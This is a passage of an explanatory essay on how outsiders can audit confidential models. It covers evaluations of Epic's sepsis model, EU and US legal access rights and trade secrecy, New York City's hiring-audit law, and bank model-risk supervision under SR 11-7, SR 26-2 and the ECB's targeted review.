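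Even so, most alerts are false. At these thresholds, staff would have to assess four to eight flagged patients to find one who develops sepsis. To identify patients who will develop it within the next 12 hours, they would face 21 to 35 alerts for each true case.

The last column of the table matters because the 60% sensitivity at Michigan excludes some sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of cases at Michigan. The model gave them no usable warning, so it caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases. The same calculation gives 54% at Emory. However, many of the excluded patients were probably already septic when they arrived,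 so no forecast could have come in time for them.

The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it is. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count toward the definition of sepsis. The effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to version 2, and doctors at all four systems had already been receiving alerts from version 1.

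### What the fairness audit could detect

Wong and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group. Beyond that, they found no major sign that the model worked better or worse for any group.

This is only partly reassuring, because the audit reported each group's sepsis rate, typical scores and AUROC, but not the sensitivity at the alert threshold. A model can have a higher AUROC in one group than another but catch a smaller share of its cases, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found at three Boston-area hospitals. For patients under 34, the AUROC was 0.87 but the model caught only 35% of cases, while for patients over 69, the AUROC was 0.75 and the model caught 67%. Younger patients get lower scores overall, so fewer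 of them reach the shared threshold.

Some groups also had too few sepsis cases. Detecting a 10-point gap in sensitivity takes about 385 true cases per group, as estimated in the previous section. Emory had 1,074 Black patients with sepsis and MetroHealth had 560, but Michigan had 137 and Oregon 53. All four systems together had only 198 Asian patients with sepsis. The definition also counts only patients whom doctors tested and treated for infection, so the audit could not include anyone whose sepsis went unnoticed. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, this kind of test will not reveal it.

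### The same scores, different results

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area. The model scored patients in 198,494 encounters in 2024, but doctors did not see the scores, so alerts could not affect the outcomes. The researchers then applied three definitions of sepsis to the same patients.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value at a balanced threshold |
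|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 7% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 6% |

A vendor who advertised an AUROC of 0.94 and a critic who reported 0.85 could both be right about the same model in the same hospitals if they defined sepsis differently. SEP-1 produces the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 produces the highest positive predictive value, partly because it counts more than twice as many cases.

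The choice of patients matters as much. In 68% of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department, and most such patients are fairly easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 rather than 0.89.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the Michigan timing test and concluded that version 2 did not lose significant accuracy when they counted only scores from before doctors acted. Their figures support this for blood cultures and antibiotics, but when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The mix of patients may also have changed, since precision rose. Wong and colleagues used whichever order came first, including lactate, and found a drop of only 0.01 to 0.03. Unlike version 1, version 2 seems to be ahead of the doctors, but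 by how much is unsettled.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations and measured its performance in two ways. When they used only each patient's highest score, as most studies do, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. They argue that the usual method overstates a model's performance because it ignores false alarms that come long before a patient falls ill, and because patients without sepsis often stay only a few hours, which gives the model little time to raise a false alarm.

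That 0.62 is low compared with other tests of single predictions. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight. The difference might come from the lack of tuning or from the way Tuttle and colleagues averaged over the stay. When scored by patient, though, the untuned model did about as well as the tuned ones. None of these studies compared tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, so it is still unclear how much tuning helps.

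### Who can run such tests?

The hospitals in these studies already had the scores, the outcomes and the time of each. Dutta and colleagues extracted their data with database queries and checked the sepsis definitions by reading 35 patient records. Wong and colleagues did their analysis in about four weeks.

The results nevertheless came late. The first Michigan study appeared three years after Epic released version 1, and evidence that the model reflected what doctors already suspected came three years after that. The test of version 2 at four health systems came out more than three years after its release, and by then hundreds of hospitals were using it. Some delay is unavoidable, because hospitals have to install a model and wait for patients' outcomes. But Emory's test data were complete by the end of September 2024, and the analysis did not start until July 2025. Patel and colleagues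 recommend that a hospital at least run a model silently before doctors rely on it, so that test results are available before the first alert goes out.

Tuning makes local tests more necessary because each hospital that retrains version 2 ends up with a slightly different model, and one hospital's results do not transfer to another. The four-system study shows how copying another hospital's alert threshold could cause missed cases. Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch 60% of its cases, while Michigan needed 14, so a hospital like Michigan that used Emory's threshold would miss many more patients.

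Tuning also helps auditors, because the hospital knows which of its records went into the retraining. Mass General Brigham retrained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024, so the training and test data did not overlap. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for tuning, according to Patel and colleagues, but the two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 11,215 between them in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need almost three years to collect enough by itself.

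Surveys suggest that many hospitals do some testing. Of those using predictive AI in 2024, 79% said they had monitored or evaluated it after launch, Healthcare Dive reports. The shares that had checked accuracy and bias, given earlier, were also well above those for 2023. But the 2024 figures include hospitals that had checked only some of their models, so the two years may not be comparable. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that hospitals in the 2024 survey estimated what share of their predictive models they had evaluated on local data. Hospitals could have counted anything from a study like the one at Mass General Brigham to a brief look at a dashboard as an evaluation.

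Hospitals also differ in their capacity to test. Those that belong to a larger system or build their own models are more likely to test for accuracy and bias, according to Healthcare Dive. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 86% of system hospitals used predictive models in 2024, against 37% of independent ones. The published tests of version 2 come from large or academic health systems. If the pattern from the nine-hospital study holds, small hospitals with less severely ill patients might well get better results than these, but few of them are able to check.

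A proposal in the medical journal JAMA in early 2024 called for a nationwide network of "assurance laboratories" to evaluate health AI models. Health systems ran the tests of Epic's sepsis model described here themselves, on their own patients. A central laboratory could publish a useful result for the untuned version 2, but it could not vouch for a version that a hospital has retrained unless it had that hospital's records. It might do more good by writing a standard test, with fixed definitions of sepsis and fixed rules on timing, for each hospital to run itself. Wong and colleagues did something similar, analysing each system's data separately without moving patient records between the four sites.

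## Who has a legal right to look inside, and what can trade secrecy block?

The hospitals that tested Epic's models already had the models' scores and the patients' outcomes. A regulator, university researcher or rejected loan applicant usually has neither, and needs a legal right of access or the vendor's consent. EU law gives public authorities wide access to many specialist models, but lawmakers have postponed the requirements that authorities would use that access to check. US regulators see less and can publish little of what they see. Independent researchers have no general right to examine a hospital's or bank's model in the EU or the US.

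### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include models that judge creditworthiness, models that price life and health insurance, and most AI in medical devices. Models that detect financial fraud are exempt, including those of the card networks, which are especially hard to audit from outside.

Two kinds of inspector can demand access. Market surveillance authorities are public bodies that check systems already on sale or in use. For a bank's model, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. Notified bodies are organisations, often private firms, that governments designate to certify certain products before sale. *Article 74* and *Annex VII*, both from the European Commission, require each kind of inspector to start with the less intrusive forms of access.

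| Stage | Market surveillance authority (Article 74) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Documentation, and the training, validation and test data | The same |
| If that is not enough | Tests and audits based on this material | More evidence or tests from the vendor, then the body's own tests |
| Last resort | Source code | The trained model, including its parameters |

Inspectors must get "full" access to the data, but only where it is relevant and only as far as their task requires. Access can be remote, so the records need not leave the vendor's computers. An authority can get the source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and has exhausted the earlier checks or found them insufficient. A notified body must meet a similar test to get the parameters.

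This order gives more protection to vendors whose advantage is a clever algorithm than to vendors whose advantage is their training data and whose code may be fairly ordinary. The authority can ask for the training data at the start, but reaches the algorithm last.

The order also does not match an auditor's main need, which is to run the finished model or see its past scores. At the middle stage, Annex VII requires a notified body to run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the vendor's. Market surveillance authorities can use an older EU regulation on product checks to acquire samples of a product and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 allows them to do so remotely.

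Notified bodies will examine few specialist models outside medicine. The official list of systems they can be designated to assess covers biometric systems and regulated products such as medical devices. Vendors of credit and insurance models assess their own compliance, so a supervisor may be the first outsider to look inside, after the model is in use.

Article 78 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires anyone who obtains information under the Act to keep it confidential. It covers trade secrets and explicitly includes source code, except where EU trade secret law permits disclosure, such as to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only what they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. Neither Article 74 nor Article 78 obliges an authority to publish the results of a check, so a hospital might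 never learn that an authority had examined its sepsis model and found it mediocre but lawful.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, did not change these access powers but delayed the duties they help enforce. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties for credit and insurance models now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in medical devices on 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, an authority has no high-risk requirements to check a model against.

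Many models may remain exempt from the high-risk duties even after those dates. A loan model that a bank starts using in November 2027, for example, will be covered only if someone later makes significant changes to its design. How many models stay exempt will depend largely on whether routine retraining counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

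The Omnibus also changed who can ask for what:

- Equality bodies and other agencies that protect fundamental rights could previously request a vendor's documentation directly. They now have to go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it for them without undue delay.
- The Commission's AI Office gained sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include medical devices and systems from financial institutions. It may appoint independent outside auditors to help it. Article 74 contains no such provision for the national authorities that will supervise most specialist models.
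- Machinery moved to a part of the Act where Article 74 does not apply, which leaves access to industrial machine models largely to other laws.

Deployers can also gain access under the Act. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, the Act's word for the firm legally responsible for it. The original vendor must then supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. A hospital that retrains a sepsis model on its own patients' data might qualify, but it would also take on the vendor's legal duties, which few hospitals would want. A vendor can avoid these obligations by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, but not if the system was high-risk from the start.

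The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets EU data protection authorities obtain all personal data, and any other information they need for their work, from firms that process personal data. The authorities' staff are bound by professional secrecy. These powers cover credit scores and patients' risk scores, but the authorities' task is to enforce data protection law, not to certify that a model is accurate.

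### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

The leading European case on secrecy in automated scoring is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment had rated her insufficiently creditworthy.

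CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm sued, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. It lost in 2019 but still gave her no further information. It had told her that it gave certain data about her equal weight, and the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, the opposite of what the operator had acted on. When the City of Vienna refused to enforce the 2019 decision, she went to court again.

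The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information CK would need to understand and check her score. The list included her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to hand over scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify the explanation. Disclosing those scores comes closest to an audit, because it would let someone compare how the model scored different people, but it would also expose those people's data.

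The CJEU held that the GDPR gives a person in CK's position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient. Telling her how much the result would have changed with different data about her could be enough. For example, the firm might tell an applicant that she would have passed with two more years at the same address.

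If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found that incompatible with the GDPR, because a national law cannot decide in advance, for every case, how to balance access against secrecy.

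### How an authority weighs a secret

The authority can first ask whether the material is a trade secret. Under EU law, information qualifies only if it is not generally known in the relevant trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lender's private loan histories would probably meet all three conditions, but the fact that its model uses age might not, if people in the industry generally know that credit models do.

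The judgment also requires proportionality, so authorities must look for a way to inform the person without infringing the rights of others. They can order full or partial disclosure, but the person should not end up learning nothing. German courts use a similar approach when competition investigators seek business secrets. In a 2024 decision, Germany's Federal Supreme Court asked whether disclosure was "suitable, necessary, and appropriate" (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

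In CK's case, an authority might order the firm to tell her which facts lowered her score and what would have raised it, but let the firm withhold the formula. The authority could inspect the other customers' scores to check that the explanation was true. That would protect the firm's secret and the other customers' privacy, but CK would have to trust the authority's reading of a model she can't see.

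Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts disputes over when and how firms should consult the authority under the ruling, and notes the extra work for the authority's staff. The authority will also need people who can test the scoring formulas it receives.

For an external auditor, the case is useful mainly because it rejects secrecy as a blanket defence. The right is narrow, because it belongs to the person affected and covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A sepsis alert that a nurse then assesses would probably not count. Even an honest explanation given to one person does not show how often the model is wrong or whether it is wrong more often for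 women.

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, propose extending the court's approach to disclosure under the AI Act. A firm would have to substantiate its secrecy claim, and an authority would rule on it and record reasons that a court could review. They focus mainly on the public summary of training data that the Act requires for general-purpose models. They argue that the legal definition of a trade secret fits bounded know-how better than huge collections of text from public sources. That argument is much weaker against a specialist vendor, whose training data are usually private and carefully guarded. Their argument that a firm shouldn't rule on its own secrecy claim applies to both general-purpose and specialist models.

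### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives social media researchers in the EU a right to apply for access to platform data, including unpublished data. Researchers in medicine and finance mostly lack such a right. The article covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers specify the data they need and apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. Their research must concern risks to society that the law defines, such as effects on public health or elections, or the platform's measures against those risks.

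The coordinator vets the researchers. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. If the application passes, the coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, arguing that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the purpose. The coordinator decides. According to the Act's preamble, a platform's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs.

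The detailed rules came into force only in October 2025, so there is little experience yet with access to non-public data. The right also needs enforcement, and in December 2025 the Commission fined the platform X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data, which a separate part of Article 40 covers.

A similar rule for health care could let a university team apply to a regulator for a vendor's outcome definition, training dates and validation results, and for permission to run the model on a set of test patients. The European Health Data Space will give approved researchers a right of access to health records, but not to vendors' models. The case for such a rule is less obvious in medicine than for social media, because hospitals can already test models on their own patients and publish the results. It is stronger for lending and payments, where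 one firm may hold the model, the inputs and the outcomes.

### What the US Food and Drug Administration sees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI models that count as medical devices. The vendor submits a description of the software and its intended use, a risk analysis and test results. In draft guidance in January 2025, the agency also recommended that vendors describe the training and test data and report performance for different patient groups. The FDA does not usually receive the source code or the parameters, and for most devices it relies on the vendor's tests instead of running the model itself.

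The federal Trade Secrets Act forbids FDA staff to reveal trade secrets from these files, and an official who does so can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For devices it authorises, the FDA publishes a summary that usually gives the intended use and some test results. An outside researcher can read the summary but has no right to the data behind it.

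If the FDA disclosed trade secrets that firms had already submitted under a promise of confidentiality, the government might have to compensate them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. But a firm that submits data when the law already provides for disclosure can't later claim that it expected secrecy. Congress therefore has much more freedom to require disclosure from future applicants than to open up what past applicants submitted.

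Many prediction tools never reach the FDA. Nonalgorithmic notes that much of the decision support inside health record software falls outside its device review.

### What US vendors have to tell hospitals

For those tools, the main federal source of information has been the model card, which ONC (2024) required in its HTI-1 rule. Among other things, the card had to state who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, and how the vendor would maintain and monitor it. Funding can matter to a doctor reading the AI's output. Medicare, for example, pays the vendors in its WISeR pilot partly from savings on denied treatments.

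HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. It set no minimum accuracy and gave outsiders no right to test a model. The cards went to the software's users, not to the public.

HTI-5, the rule that abolishes the cards on 28 December, also ends the risk management duty. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed dropping the cards. ONC replied that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. That rule requires hospitals, among others, to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the tools they use, but it does not require vendors to tell them how the tools work. Hospitals must therefore still look for bias, but they lose a federal guarantee of information that would help them find it. They can still save copies of the current cards before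 the cards disappear.

Once its delayed rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require vendors to give deployers instructions similar to the model card that US vendors will no longer have to provide. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups and information about the data used to build it. A company that sells the same product in the EU and the US will have to write these instructions anyway, so an American hospital could ask for them.

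### Required audits with little access

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

The auditor's main calculation is an impact ratio. If a tool passes 100 of 400 men (25%) and 60 of 300 women (20%), the ratio for women is 20 ÷ 25, or 0.80. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks suitable people, since a tool that chose at random would score close to 1. It would not detect the fault mentioned in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, where an AI interview app gave 6 out of 9 for English competency to a reporter who answered entirely in German.

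For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. The study calls the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that the law does not apply.

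Employers have an incentive not to publish their ratios. Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, while the fine for publishing nothing starts at $500 and rises to at most $1,500 for each later violation.

The city's rules bar people from auditing a tool if they helped develop or use it, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial stake in either. But the employer or vendor chooses the auditor, pays the fee and supplies the data, and the law gives the auditor no power to demand more. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

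Enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did not make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found 17 among the same companies. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

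An auditor can comply fully with New York City's Local Law 144 while seeing only a table of applicants and outcomes that the client prepared. Barring auditors from owning shares in the client is sensible, but it does little for their independence if the client also decides what they may examine. By contrast, the monitor at the lender Upstart had a contract that let it choose its own tests.

### The vendors' objections

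Vendors have three serious objections to outside access: leaks, copying and cost.

A leak could harm patients and borrowers as well as the firm. Every extra copy of a training set gives thieves another target, and a regulator's computers are not necessarily safer than a vendor's. But an inspector seldom needs a copy. Article 74 provides for remote access, and the inspector can run an analysis on the vendor's system and take away only the results. This reduces the risk of a leak but does not remove it, since someone still has to secure the connection and check what data leaves the system.

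The risk of copying is a stronger objection, particularly to private auditors who also work for competitors. An auditor can return every document and still remember which inputs worked and which approaches failed, and it is hard to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who uses what they remember. Temporarily banning auditors from working for rivals after an audit would help, but it would shrink an already small pool of qualified people. The objection is weaker against a public supervisor, which doesn't sell models, and barely applies to a request for accuracy figures or an outcome definition.

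Drug companies made similar arguments against the release of clinical trial reports. In two judgments in January 2020, the CJEU ruled that such reports are not presumed confidential. A company that wants to keep a passage secret has to explain specifically how releasing it would cause harm. The same standard would suit validation reports for medical AI, which are much closer to trial results than to source code.

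*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the US health department estimates HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, so we can't tell from it what the model cards cost. Some of the saving will also become extra work for hospitals, because it is cheaper for a vendor to write one document than for hundreds of customers to request it separately. A full inspection could be a heavy burden for a small firm. The Omnibus partly addresses this with a simplified documentation form for smaller companies, which notified bodies must accept.

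Firms can also grant deep access when no law requires it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and likened them to resident bank examiners. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that can publish independently, although the company may redact confidential information and request delays. A vendor of hospital or credit models could sign a similar agreement. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, the vendor could decline to renew the agreement after an unwelcome report.

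## How do bank supervisors check confidential models?

Bank supervisors have access that most outside auditors lack. Their examiners can read a bank's model files, question the people who built a model, and restrict its use, and the bank cannot refuse by citing trade secrets. But a large bank can have hundreds of models, far more than examiners could inspect, so banks do most of the checking themselves. Supervisors judge how well banks do this checking, inspect some models on site, and compare the results of different banks' models.

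### Effective challenge

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to detect fraud and to work out how much capital they need against losses. Model risk is the potential for harm when a model is wrong or someone misuses it, and model risk management is the work of finding and limiting that harm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks relied on models that underestimated how often losses would strike together, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, recalls. US regulators responded with the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

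The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. According to the regulators, effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Suppose a bank's lending team builds a model to predict default using only records from years of low unemployment. A reviewer whose bonus depends on loan growth has a reason not to report this limitation. A reviewer with no training in statistics may not notice it, and one who reports to the head of lending can be overruled.

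The regulators did not expect a model's users to challenge it enough, because people seldom question a result that favours them. They wanted banks to study overrides, the cases in which staff reject the model's output. If loan officers often overrule a model that predicts loan defaults and turn out to be right, the model probably needs improvement.

The reviewers who carry out effective challenge usually work for the bank, so it is not an external audit. But it produces written evidence that an examiner can read later, including the objections that managers chose to ignore.

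### Three parts of validation

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and divides validation, the check that a model works as expected, into three parts:

- Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, assumptions and data. For a default model, the reviewer might ask why the bank chose its inputs and whether past borrowers resemble current applicants. If a model's theory is hard to assess, the agencies suggest comparing it with other models or using tools that show which inputs drive its results.
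- Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 2% risk of default and 5% defaulted, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

Reviewers need outside-the-box access to judge a model's conceptual soundness, but they can analyse outcomes using only its past scores and borrowers' repayment records. Those records take time to build up, because a borrower may default years after the bank makes the loan. The 2011 guidance therefore recommended using early-warning measures soon after a model's launch, alongside the slower analysis of outcomes.

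### What changed in 2026

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, with simpler steps for small banks | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Periodic review | Every model, at least once a year | No set interval |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | The rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisational structure |
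| Vendor's evidence | Banks should require it | Banks should develop an understanding of the model |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Departure from the guidance | Banks should make sure their practices conform | No supervisory criticism for this alone (already the rule since 2021) |

Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's summary, notes that the agencies also dropped the term "model owner" and the explicit duties of a bank's board. They narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods, which leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists other documents the OCC withdrew the same day, including its 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models.

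The change in the last row of the table is smaller than it looks, because regulations that the agencies adopted in 2021, which SR 26-2 cites, already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. An examiner who finds that a bank never tested its default model therefore needs another ground for criticism. The agencies can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. KPMG, in *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*, interprets this as requiring a link between the weak management and the unsafe practice or violation. That link may be hard to show before the bank has lost money.

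Supporters welcome the flexibility. The American Bankers Association said the guidance created room for responsible innovation, American Banker reports. Patomak points out that banks can now concentrate on the models that matter most to them. Reviewing every minor model each year was not the best use of scarce reviewers. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models annually.

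According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. The American Banker article predicts that less will change in practice and that examiners will keep asking about effective challenge. The article notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule despite its label.

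### When the vendor withholds the method

Banks buy many of their models, and the vendor may refuse to reveal the code, the training data or the method. In 2011 the regulators told banks to require evidence from the vendor about the model's design, its test results, and the conditions in which it might fail. They also told banks to check how well the training data represented their own customers. If the code stayed secret, a bank could rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs slightly to see how the output changes. The regulators also wanted banks to have a plan in case the vendor went out of business.

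In the new guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that a bank using a vendor's model may not receive the code, data or method it would have for its own model. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to keep comparing its predictions with outcomes. An outside party may validate the model.

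The 2026 guidance does not tell banks how to understand a design that the vendor keeps secret. Comparing predictions with outcomes would show that a model that predicts loan defaults had become inaccurate, but not that the vendor had trained it on the wrong borrowers. The old wording also helped a bank's buyers negotiate, because they could tell a vendor that federal regulators expected the evidence. They have now lost much of that argument, in the same year that US hospitals are losing their right to model cards.

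### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to choose suitable controls. They also planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

Conventional default models remain covered, but newer specialist models may be hard to classify. For example, Mastercard describes its transaction model as generative AI, although fraud detection is among its first intended uses. A bank that received only a fraud score from such a model could argue that the model is either conventional or generative.

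Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the exclusion does not free banks from managing the risk. Examiners were already asking banks about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools to check banks' use of AI even without new federal rules.

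Other supervisors have since given their examiners more guidance. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework issued in November, covers generative and agentic systems in lending, fraud detection and other areas. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new name for AI in general. The OCC advises examiners to look at the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication, since a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced one that drafts internal memos. However, the framework creates no requirements or supervisory expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026)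 explains.

### Inside 65 European banks

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has published the most detailed account of an inspection of banks' confidential models. Many of these banks use internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The models estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year and the share of the loan that the bank would then lose. Lower estimates usually reduce the capital requirement, so banks have a reason to prefer optimistic models. Supervisors must approve each model before a bank can use it for this purpose.

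The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. Of these, 161 examined models of credit risk, 31 models of trading losses, and 8 models of the risk that the other party to a trade fails to pay, according to the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*. There were too many credit models to inspect them all, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending or whose performance seemed doubtful. The chosen models covered about two thirds of the relevant lending.

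Each bank answered a standard data request, and the inspectors then applied the same techniques to all of them. They checked the quality of the data as well as the models. Specialists from the ECB and several national authorities compared the draft reports, so that similar faults would lead to similar findings and no authority would favour its own country's banks. Each bank received the final report, followed by a binding decision with deadlines for fixing the faults.

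The inspectors made more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them of high severity. For models of consumer and small-business loans, 67% of investigations found at least one severe problem with the estimated probability of default. Of the investigations that reviewed the estimated loss after a default, 95% found at least one severe problem with that estimate. Many models were poor at separating risky borrowers from safe ones. Large companies default so rarely that banks had to rely heavily on outside data to model lending to them.

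Some of the 5,800 findings arose because national authorities had interpreted the rules differently or because the rules had been unclear, rather than because of errors in models. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using internal models, but 74% of its 253 decisions contained at least one "limitation", such as a ban on using a model for certain loans or an order to raise its estimates.

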